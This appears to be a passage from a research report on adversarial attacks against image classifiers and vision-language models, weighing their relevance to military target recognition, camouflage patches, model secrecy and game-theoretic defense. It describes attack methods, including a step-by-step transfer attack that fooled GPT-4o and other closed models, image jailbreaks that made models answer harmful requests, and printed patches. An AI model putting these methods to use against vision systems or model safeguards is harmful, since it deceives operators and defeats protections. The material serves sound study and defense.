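Progress on the standard benchmarks has been slow since then. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the internal signals of an already trained network. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* compared 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. It still listed this method first for each dataset and found no entry newer than 2024. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

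The extra 1.6 points need independent testing because they were measured with AutoAttack, and a step that suppresses small variations might also hide gradients. Tramèr and colleagues broke a loosely similar defense that suppressed all but the largest signals.

| Dataset and budget | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Break-even share of attacked pictures |
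|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 16% |

None of the theorems proves that the gaps between robust and ordinary models in this table are unavoidable. Part of each gap exists because the best ordinary models use different designs. Where *VanillaBench* could compare robust and ordinary networks of identical design, the robust ones were less accurate on unaltered pictures, on average by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, although the counterpart used an older training recipe.

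The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary image classifiers has narrowed. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the average accuracy of robust models rose from 60% for those published in 2020 to 77% for those published in 2024, while the accuracy of the best ordinary models barely changed. At least part of the accuracy lost in the earlier robust models therefore came from how engineers designed and trained them.

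The robust model is less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures, so it helps the defender only when someone attacks. The last column of the table shows the share of pictures that must be attacked before the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall, assuming that attacks always fool the ordinary model. That share is 7% on CIFAR-10 and nearly a third on CIFAR-100. These figures treat all mistakes as equally harmful, so a defender for whom a successful deception is much worse than an ordinary error should switch to the robust model at a lower share.

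## Large pretrained vision and vision-language models

The classifiers on RobustBench learn a fixed list of labels from one collection of pictures. Many newer systems start instead from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. Such a model is trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains, which might make it harder to fool, but an attacker can often download the same model that the defender's system is built on.

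### How CLIP works and where it is reused

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. For picture $j$ in a batch of $b$ pairs, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_j^t)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{b}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_k^t)/\tau\big)}$$

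Here $z_j^x$ is the embedding of picture $j$, $z_k^t$ the embedding of text $k$, $\mathrm{sim}$ a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\tau$ a learned scale. The loss is small when the picture's embedding is much closer to that of its own text than to those of the other texts in the batch. A corresponding term compares each text with the pictures in the batch.

CLIP needs no fixed list of labels. An operator writes "a photo of a truck", "a photo of a tree" and so on, and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model on those labels.

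Many vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text, also contain CLIP's image encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models, as users of the same version. A connector, a small set of extra layers, passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes the answer one word or fragment at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a picture $x$ is therefore a product:

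$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{l} p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next fragment, given the picture and the fragments already written. The language model in these systems receives the encoder's output rather than the pixels, so if an attacker corrupts that output, a more capable language model still receives the same corrupted input. Some newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, use their own encoders.

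### Natural change and deliberate attack

Broad training data does help models handle natural changes in images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani et al., 2025) cites several studies which found that CLIP encoders cope better with common corruptions, such as blur, fog and snow. They also cope fairly well with changes of style, even from photograph to sketch, where almost every pixel differs. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) reports that one CLIP encoder correctly classified 74.9% of ImageNet photographs and 59.6% of sketches of the same kinds of object.

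When an attacker knew the same encoder's parameters and could change each color value by 2/255, which is invisible to people, the encoder's accuracy fell to zero on ImageNet and to 0.1% or less on each of 13 other datasets.

The likely reason is that CLIP was trained on web images, which include many sketches and foggy streets but almost no images optimized to fool it. Scale may give some protection against attacks not tailored to one model, since Huang and colleagues found that large encoders trained on large datasets were among the hardest to fool with a single all-purpose pattern. But a recognition model's good performance in bad weather and unfamiliar terrain does not show that it can resist attack.

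### Making a model write the attacker's sentence

An attacker with full access can often dictate what a vision-language model writes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) chose a sentence and searched for the small change to a picture that made OpenFlamingo most likely to produce it. With changes limited to 1/255 and 500 search steps, the model wrote "Please reset your password" for 52% of the pictures. At 4/255 it did so every time. A longer sentence about the side effects of vaccination was harder to force, and the attack succeeded for 4% of the pictures at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255.

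The number of steps mattered as much here as in the tests of image classifiers. In a smaller trial at 1/255, the attack's success rate rose from 0% after 10 steps to 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps in their main tests because running more was not feasible.

Attackers need much less effort to make a model describe an image wrongly than to make it produce a description they choose. On a common score that compares captions with human ones, OpenFlamingo fell from 84 to under 10 with an attack budget of 1/255, and to 1.7 with a budget of 4/255. Human captions assigned to the pictures at random score about 3, which is higher than the model's score at the larger budget.

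### Written words

Some attacks on CLIP need no optimization. Pictures on the web often contain writing, such as shop signs and product labels, that matches the accompanying text, so CLIP learned to treat a written word as evidence of the thing it names. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues exploited this in a typographic attack by sticking a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, which CLIP then classified as an iPod.

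Such an attack requires only a pen and a piece of paper, with no knowledge of the encoder's parameters. It still works when photographed because the letters are meant to be legible. A person looking at the picture would notice it immediately, but this helps only when someone reviews the images.

We can only infer whether a crew could protect a truck by painting "tractor" on its roof. It might work against a model built on CLIP if the drone's camera can resolve the letters. An ordinary detector such as YOLOv2 was not trained on captions, so the word's meaning should not affect it, though the painted pattern might still cause errors.

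### From public encoders to closed models

The attacker in the experiments of Schlarmann and Hein had the whole model. Huang and colleagues asked how far an attacker can get with public encoders alone, using one fixed pattern that can be added to any picture. They optimized the pattern, with a budget of 12/255, on a pool of CLIP encoders. At each step the attack worked on the encoders that it was currently fooling least. They then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool and measured success as the share of ordinary accuracy that the pattern destroyed:

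| Encoders in the pool | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The attack also takes little compute. With a pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 days on one graphics processor and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8 days. The effect on complete vision-language models was weaker. On one standard set of photographs, the best pattern reduced the caption scores of four models by 29% to 64%.

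Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, went after commercial models whose internals are secret. Their attack makes one picture resemble another in the embeddings of three public CLIP encoders:

1. Choose a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content the model should report.
2. Crop a random region covering at least half of the source picture and enlarge it to full size.
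3. Change the pixels so that the encoders place the crop closer to the target picture.
4. Repeat for 300 steps with a new crop each time, staying within the budget.

They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered pictures. With 100 pictures, the success rates were as follows:

| Model | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
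| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

The random crops accounted for most of the attack's success. Matching whole pictures brought the embeddings closer together on the public encoders but rarely fooled the commercial models, which suggests that this version overfitted to the public encoders. Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. The attack succeeded 94% of the time against OpenAI's o1, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning happens only in text.

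Li and colleagues defined success generously, however. They had the commercial model describe both pictures, and counted a success if a language model rated the descriptions' similarity above 0.3. At the largest budget, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least half of the target's keywords in 54% of cases and all of them in 13%. Someone hiding a truck could succeed with much less than a full match, since the description only has to leave out the truck.

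Tests on 2026 models confirm how much the definition of success matters. AnyAttack, an older method, succeeded 42% of the time against GPT-4o in tests by Li and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) raised the required similarity to 0.8, and AnyAttack then succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against each of six closed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

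In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) match parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, and simulate changes in exposure and color during the search. They report that this consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods to their use of only the encoder's final layer, so the attacks may still have room to improve.

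An attacker's success also depends on how closely the target's encoder resembles their own. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack fooled a CLIP encoder 82% of the time, the related EVA-CLIP 52% of the time, and two less closely related encoders 45% and 39% of the time. These results, which the paper calls preliminary, suggest that an unusual encoder might halve the attacker's success rate but would not stop the attack.

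### Why control over a model's text often fails to transfer

The success against commercial models seems to contradict an earlier and larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open models and optimized images to make a model give helpful answers to harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was built for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

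The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical components and trained on overlapping data, the image raised the second model's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model under attack. An attacker with eight models this similar to the target could raise the target's score to near the maximum, but this failed when the target's connector had been trained in a separate first stage. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable attacks despite serious effort, but they do not claim that such attacks are impossible.

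Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose two models give the same answer to every input, but the second stores its internal numbers in a rotated form. A change to the input harms both equally. A change made directly to the internal numbers of the first model points in a more or less random direction in the second. If the models use $H$ internal numbers and the rotation is random, the average size of the effect that carries over is about

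$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of the original. For $H$ = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and it is as likely to work against the attacker as for the attacker. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture reaches the language model as a change to its internal numbers. An image tuned to steer one language model is therefore unlikely to steer another, unless their connectors happen to deliver pictures in a similar form. When the forms were similar enough, their image jailbreaks did transfer.

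Gupta and colleagues' argument indirectly suggests how the findings of Li and Schaeffer can both hold. Li and colleagues changed what the picture seemed to show. Any model that describes pictures has to extract that content, however it represents it internally, and encoders trained on similar data extract it in similar ways. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a much more specific signal to make a particular language model stop refusing requests.

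An experiment by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues fits this reading. They altered pictures to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions and showed them to LLaVA, which has the same encoder but a different connector and language model. LLaVA's caption score dropped from about 116 to 26. Pictures altered to spoil LLaVA's captions lowered OpenFlamingo's score from about 80 to 8. In target recognition, the attacker usually wants a wrong description but doesn't need to control its exact text, so the relevant attacks are the more transferable kind.

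### What robust fine-tuning gains and loses

Defenders can apply adversarial training to an existing encoder, which is far cheaper than training a new one. The older method, TeCoA, attacks ImageNet pictures and trains the encoder to match them to the correct ImageNet labels. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that this tends to overfit. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues proposed a method without labels, called FARE, which minimizes

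$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ the new one, $x$ a picture and $z$ the worst altered version within the budget. The new encoder learns to give attacked pictures the embeddings that the original gave the unaltered ones. If it succeeds, an engineer can swap it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

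The gains are large. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write six chosen sentences, with 25 pictures each and 10,000 search steps. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at a budget of 2/255. With an encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, none succeeded even at 4/255. Zero-shot accuracy for that encoder shows what the protection costs:

| Pictures | Original encoder, unaltered | Fine-tuned, unaltered | Fine-tuned, attacked at 2/255 | Fine-tuned, attacked at 4/255 |
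|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.9% | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| Sketches | 59.6% | 56.7% | 41.6% | 30.9% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| Aircraft types | 31.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.6% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| Average of 13 datasets, without ImageNet | 73.1% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned encoder's 33% accuracy at 4/255 is well below the best dedicated classifier's 62% but far above the original encoder's zero. The results are worst on the satellite images. These show ten kinds of land use, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned encoder does little better even without an attack. This is probably because the fine-tuning used only ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs taken from the ground. FARE needs no labels, so an army could try it on its own overhead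 imagery, but these results do not show whether that would solve the problem.

The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Huang and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders do not resist patches, or changes limited by their total length. An existing attack with a much larger budget of 64/255 made LLaVA comply with 23 of 40 harmful requests when the model used the fine-tuned encoder, and 36 when it used the original. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues warn that even this result may overstate robustness, because such attacks are still improving.

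### A military system built on a public encoder

None of these experiments tested a military system, so what follows is inference. Suppose an army builds a recognition system on a public encoder and keeps everything else secret. An enemy who works out which encoder it is has full knowledge of the part that determines what the system sees. The captions that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo got wrong together suggest that secrecy about the remaining parts would offer little protection against misrecognition. An enemy who does not know which encoder it is can build the attack on several public ones, as Li and colleagues did. (What an enemy can find out in wartime is a separate question.)

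Further training on military imagery would change the encoder and probably weaken such attacks, though by how much is hard to predict. In one test by Schaeffer and colleagues, an image built for an early version of a model lost most of its effect after the model went through two more rounds of training. But that image was meant to control the model's text, which is the less transferable kind of attack.

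The success rates do not carry over to a painted truck, because Li and colleagues could adjust every pixel in the picture, including the background, while a crew controls only the surface of its vehicle and whatever it places nearby. The crew's design must also work from many angles and distances. However, a fine-tuned encoder that resists faint changes may still be fooled by a boldly painted pattern.

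Systems that share an encoder are also more likely to fail together. If a drone's recognition model and a separate system that analyzes satellite pictures agree, a commander might treat that as confirmation. But if both use the same encoder, one pattern could mislead both, and an enemy could reuse it against every other system with that encoder. Using different encoders would reduce this risk, though the preliminary figures from *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* suggest that a fair share of attacks would still carry over.

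## What an enemy in war can know about a model

Most of the attacks that broke published defenses came from researchers who knew how the defense worked and often had a full copy of the model. Security researchers deliberately assume such an attacker. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key in minutes but needs far longer to replace a whole system.

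The closest thing a recognition model has to a cipher's key is its weights, the numbers set during training, which the defender can replace by training again. Changing a cipher's key makes the old one useless for reading new messages, but an attack built on one model often also works on another. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much protection secret weights give.

### Are the attackers in research papers realistic?

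Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most defense papers assume attackers unlike any in the real world. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

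An older paper advises designers to assume that they can keep very little secret from an attacker, but it cautions that assuming the attacker knows the algorithm and all the data may be too pessimistic. For example, a social media site might ban a user after one forbidden upload, which leaves the user little chance to study its filter.

An attacker who knows nothing about a model can still make it fail. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken using changes within the limit it was designed to resist. They drew a line at a random angle across each picture, using no information about the classifier's weights, design or training data, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Real enemies usually know less than the attackers in research papers, but they can also make much larger changes.

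### From full knowledge to none

An enemy's knowledge of a model can include any of the following:

- **Weights.** The attacker has the trained model, can compute its gradients and can try out any design on it.
- **Training data.** The attacker can train a substitute model on the same pictures.
- **Architecture.** The attacker knows the network's design and can build a similar one, but has to collect and label pictures for it.
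- **Queries.** The attacker can show the model chosen inputs and see how it responds.
- **Observed failures.** The attacker sees only what the model happens to hit or miss.

In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured the value of the first three. They trained a small network to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker without the weights trained a substitute network and relied on attacks transferring from it to the original.

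| What the attacker has | Accuracy lost, in points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Keeping everything secret from the attacker raised the model's accuracy under attack by only 10 percentage points, to 18%, which is still useless. Keeping only the weights secret raised it by 2 points. When the attacker had no inside knowledge and also had to train on heavily blurred pictures, to imitate a different camera, the model's accuracy was still only 20%.

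Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the weights and training data first. The accuracy figures barely support that order, since knowing the architecture helped the attacker about as much as knowing the data. But secrecy also makes an attack more work, because an enemy without the training data has to find and label thousands of pictures.

One experiment tested a defense similar to changing a stolen key. The defender splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on each, and switches to another model if an enemy steals the one in use. Because each model learns from only a third of the data, these models kept just 10% to 12% accuracy under an attack built with no inside knowledge, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. The defender would lose nearly as much accuracy by splitting the data as by having the model stolen.

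Shuffling every picture's pixels in a secret order before classification is closer to using a real key. It made the attacks much less effective, whatever the attacker knew about the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. An attacker who learned the order could include the shuffle when computing gradients, a case Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

The RAND experiment has clear limits. Its network was much less accurate than those anyone could download, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so uniform that a substitute trained on them resembles the original. The one-step attack was also weak. An attacker who has an unprotected network's weights can usually reduce its accuracy to zero with a many-step search, so full knowledge may help an attacker more than the table shows.

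The network also had no defense. Secrecy helped much more in Mądry and colleagues' tests of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy barely lowered its accuracy. Secrecy may therefore be more useful with adversarial training than in place of it.

### The Jeep experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well an attack with full knowledge works outdoors. They drove a Jeep Wrangler through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They trained three detectors, one on drone footage of a Humvee and two on satellite pictures of towns. For each, they designed printable patches meant to work at different sizes, and placed them on the Jeep and along its route.

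When the researchers added the patches digitally to the detectors' own training pictures, detection fell almost to zero for all three. The printed patches were much less effective. From a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), they made detectors box the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which hardly hides it. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

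The comparison is imperfect because none of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even when it had no patch. Still, all three detected the Jeep in most frames without a patch.

The 100-foot limit applies only to this camera and these patches. Woo and Lee later lowered detection scores with car-roof patches filmed from about 130 and 200 feet. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 40 metres of ground from 100 feet, a patch one metre wide spans 48 pixels, but only 12 from 400 feet. A zoom lens would restore both the lost pixels and the patch's effect.

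The best defense is therefore a detector that can recognize a vehicle from very few pixels, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. For aircraft watching from as far as 250 km away, they estimate that an attacker would need patches at least the size of a football field. Distance doesn't protect a small drone that flies right up to its target, because its camera will eventually be close enough to resolve the pattern on a patch.

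### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues make a further argument that would apply even to a very good patch. Suppose it fools the detector in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames per second, the detector still finds the vehicle on average once every

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

They consider this enough for good software to track the vehicle. They assumed the 99% rather than measuring it, and in a note in the report they also assumed that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

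Neighboring frames are almost the same picture. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves only 33 cm between them, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. A simple way to see the effect is to suppose that each result lasts for a fixed time before a new, independent one replaces it:

| How long each result lasts | Average wait for the first detection | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
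|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | 1 in 70 million |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 94% |
| The drone's whole pass | No detection in 99% of passes | 99% |

The detector succeeds in 1% of frames in every row, but in the lower rows those frames come in long runs. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and the answer would vary with the drone's speed and path. Correlation between frames can also hurt the attacker. In the Jeep experiment, flying higher made the patches fail in frame after frame.

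The estimate also depends on what the software does with a single detection. If it needs three in a row to avoid false alarms, and frames are independent, the average wait rises from 3.3 seconds to more than nine hours. Good tracking software can combine detections farther apart, but a truck at 50 km/h covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the software must work out which detections belong to the same truck.

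By the same arithmetic, a decoy that fools the detector in only 1% of independent frames would produce a false target every 3.3 seconds. RAND concluded that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, but it tested only attacks that hide objects and left decoys for future work, so its conclusion does not cover decoys.

### What GARD and SABER set out to test

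DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two programs on these questions. The first, GARD, looked for defenses that work against broad categories of attack. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency as saying that the field "appears increasingly pessimistic" because defenses may be much harder to develop than attacks.

On its page for the GARD program, DARPA promises tests in realistic scenarios rather than by simple measures that may have little to do with security. The products it lists are mostly tools for testing and research: a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox of attacks and defenses, a collection of images of physical patches, and sample defenses for practice. DARPA released them to the public, and GARD's program manager, quoted by MeriTalk, compared this to cryptography, where technology improves if designers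 let people "take a run at things".

The second program, SABER, tests attacks on military systems in field conditions. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes earlier laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. Most researchers had full control of the input and direct access to the weights, and few considered how an enemy would obtain either.

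In one SABER exercise, an attacking team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle; in the other, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team can combine printed patches, hacking and electronic interference, but it receives no passwords or weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". They could therefore measure how much knowing a model helps an attacker against real vehicles, as RAND did with small photographs.

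The program scores the attacking team by more than the damage it does. The formula, which program manager Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented to bidders, is

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. If the three weights are equal, a slow, expensive attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to a tenth ($T = 0.9$, $C = 0.8$) scores 1.7, while a quick, cheap one that halves the speed ($T = C = 0.2$) scores 3.3. By this measure, as under the cost claim, the time and cost of producing an attack matter as well as its effect.

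SABER assesses vulnerability and does not develop defenses. It apparently had no published results by October 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company that builds physical attacks for the program, announced its two-year contract only in May of that year. Results may stay secret, because SABER is classified and DARPA has to approve anything its contractors publish.

### How knowledge of a model leaks

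A drone that recognizes targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board. DARPA told SABER's bidders to assume that drones run small recognition models on their own graphics hardware. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may therefore obtain the model's weights. Encryption makes this harder, but the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an enemy with intact hardware and enough time may still extract them. A model that analyzes satellite pictures on a guarded server is much less exposed.

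A captured drone may be more useful to an enemy for testing than for its weights. RAND's team had full knowledge of its detectors and designed patches that worked digitally, but the patches failed from above 100 feet. An enemy with a working drone can point it at painted trucks, see which designs fool it and from what distance, and correct the designs before sending out a convoy.

Enemies can also learn about a model without capturing anything. If a system uses a public encoder, they can download it and build attacks that often transfer to the rest of the system. Even when the weights are secret, the general design may be easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues remark that an enemy who hears of an image-recognition system can be fairly certain that it uses a convolutional network, the standard design at the time. Zhang and colleagues used the same well-known public design for all three of their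 own Jeep detectors.

Spies and hackers can also target the training data or the weights. DARPA explicitly allows SABER's attackers to extract weights from a system by hacking. But an intruder in the defender's network may no longer need an adversarial patch, because they could alter the sensor data directly or do something more destructive. RAND's scenario excludes digital attacks for this reason.

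Watching what the enemy strikes is the slowest way to learn about a model. Suppose that drones hit 20% of unpainted trucks on each trip and that a new paint pattern halves this rate. By standard statistical rules, crews would need about 200 trips with the paint and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the paint reduced the rate to 2%, they would need only about 45 of each. Watching can therefore reveal a very effective pattern, but it is a poor way to improve a mediocre one. Crews also can't tell whether a drone missed a truck because of the paint, the weather or the pilot.

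An enemy's knowledge of a model also goes out of date when the defender updates the model. But if engineers only retrain the same design on the same data, the enemy may lose little. In the second row of RAND's CIFAR-10 table, which matches this case, the attacker had the data and the design but not the exact weights, and the attack was only 2 points weaker. Adding examples of a known pattern to the training data protects better against that pattern.

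### What secrecy cannot protect against

Some attacks need no knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of disguising a speaker from voice-identification software, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The software was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. An adversarial attack that required full knowledge of a speech model reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% drop in the sampling rate, too small for people to notice, seriously reduced the software's accuracy.

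The comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack because its designers built it to fool transcription software. The attack was also very hard to deliver, since noise from recording and radio transmission destroyed its effect. The cruder methods are easier to detect, and Zhang and colleagues think defenders could counter the lower sampling rate by training on recordings at many rates. But a defender who kept every detail of the model secret would still be vulnerable to the cruder methods.

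Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing a model and finding its weaknesses. An army can partly make up for this by publishing its methods while keeping the weights and training data secret, and by giving an internal team full access. Kerckhoffs recommended something similar for ciphers, but a model, unlike a cipher, may still be easy to fool after its secret part changes.

### Which laboratory findings apply in the field

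The most relevant finding is that an attacker does not need the model's weights. Carlini and Wagner fooled a defended digit classifier using only a copy trained on different data, and RAND's attacker did almost as much damage with no inside knowledge as with full knowledge. Both results come from small digital images, so the percentages may not hold for a drone's detector, but the results still make it unwise to rely on secrecy as the main defense.

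Success rates measured on digital pictures do not carry over to the field. A truck crew cannot choose the camera angle or repeat a search thousands of times against the live system. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the published examples were chosen because they worked best. An attack that succeeds almost every time in a laboratory may therefore fail from most heights and angles, though the Jeep experiment is too small to show how often.

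The robustness claim assumes an attacker who knows how the defense works and designs around it. Such an attacker is still realistic to plan for, because an enemy who captures a working drone could learn how its defense works and test designs against it. Other enemies would have to guess, and might lose trucks testing their guesses.

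## Game models of attacker and defender

An enemy who studies a captured drone before designing an attack has the advantage of moving last. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can measure that advantage and how much a defender who has to move first can reduce it by keeping part of their choice hidden.

### Two detectors and a hidden choice

Suppose that a defender has two detectors, A and B, and that a truck crew knows two ways of hiding from them. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds:

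| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attack 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The attacker wants this probability to be high and the defender wants it to be low. In a zero-sum game like this one, whatever one side gains, the other loses.

If the defender commits to a detector and the attacker sees which one, the attacker picks the attack that works best against it and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the attacker has to paint the truck first and the defender sees the paint before choosing a detector, the attack succeeds with probability only 0.2. Both sides have the same options in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the order of moves.

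A defender who moves first can still do better than 0.9 by choosing at random. A plan that picks among several options with set probabilities is a mixed strategy, while a pure strategy always picks the same one. If the defender uses detector A with probability $p$, the two attacks succeed with probabilities

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2p + 0.9(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ both equal 0.55, and any other value of $p$ raises one of them. If the attacker also chooses each attack with probability 0.5, neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium.

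The attacker may know the odds, as long as the result of each draw stays hidden. An army could load detector A onto half of its drones and detector B onto the rest. An enemy who captured one drone could study its detector, but would not know which detector the next drone carried.

If the attacker also has a third attack that beats either detector with probability 0.7, the even mix limits the attacker's success probability to 0.7 instead of 0.55. Randomizing then lowers that probability by 0.20 rather than 0.35, compared with always using the same detector. The defender couldn't do better by changing the odds or by seeing the paint before choosing a detector. If the third attack succeeded with probability 0.9 against both detectors, randomizing would be worthless. The value of randomizing therefore depends on how poorly attacks transfer between the defender's models.

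A defender with enough computing power could instead run both detectors on every picture and report a truck if either finds one. If their errors were independent, attacks 1 and 2 would each succeed with probability 0.18 and attack 3 with probability 0.49. Real detectors, however, tend to fail on the same pictures. Running both also makes it easier to use decoys, because a decoy has to fool only one detector.

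### A spam filter that anticipates the spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model of this kind, in which a spammer tries to get email past a filter. Words common in spam raise a message's score, and words common in ordinary mail lower it. In one version of the game, each added word costs the spammer 1, and each spam message that gets through earns 20. The spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets a message past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than the message would earn.

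The defender then builds a new filter around this behavior. For each incoming message $x'$, the new filter calculates how likely it is that a spammer started from some other message and turned it into this one:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$, which is $x$ itself if no change is worthwhile.

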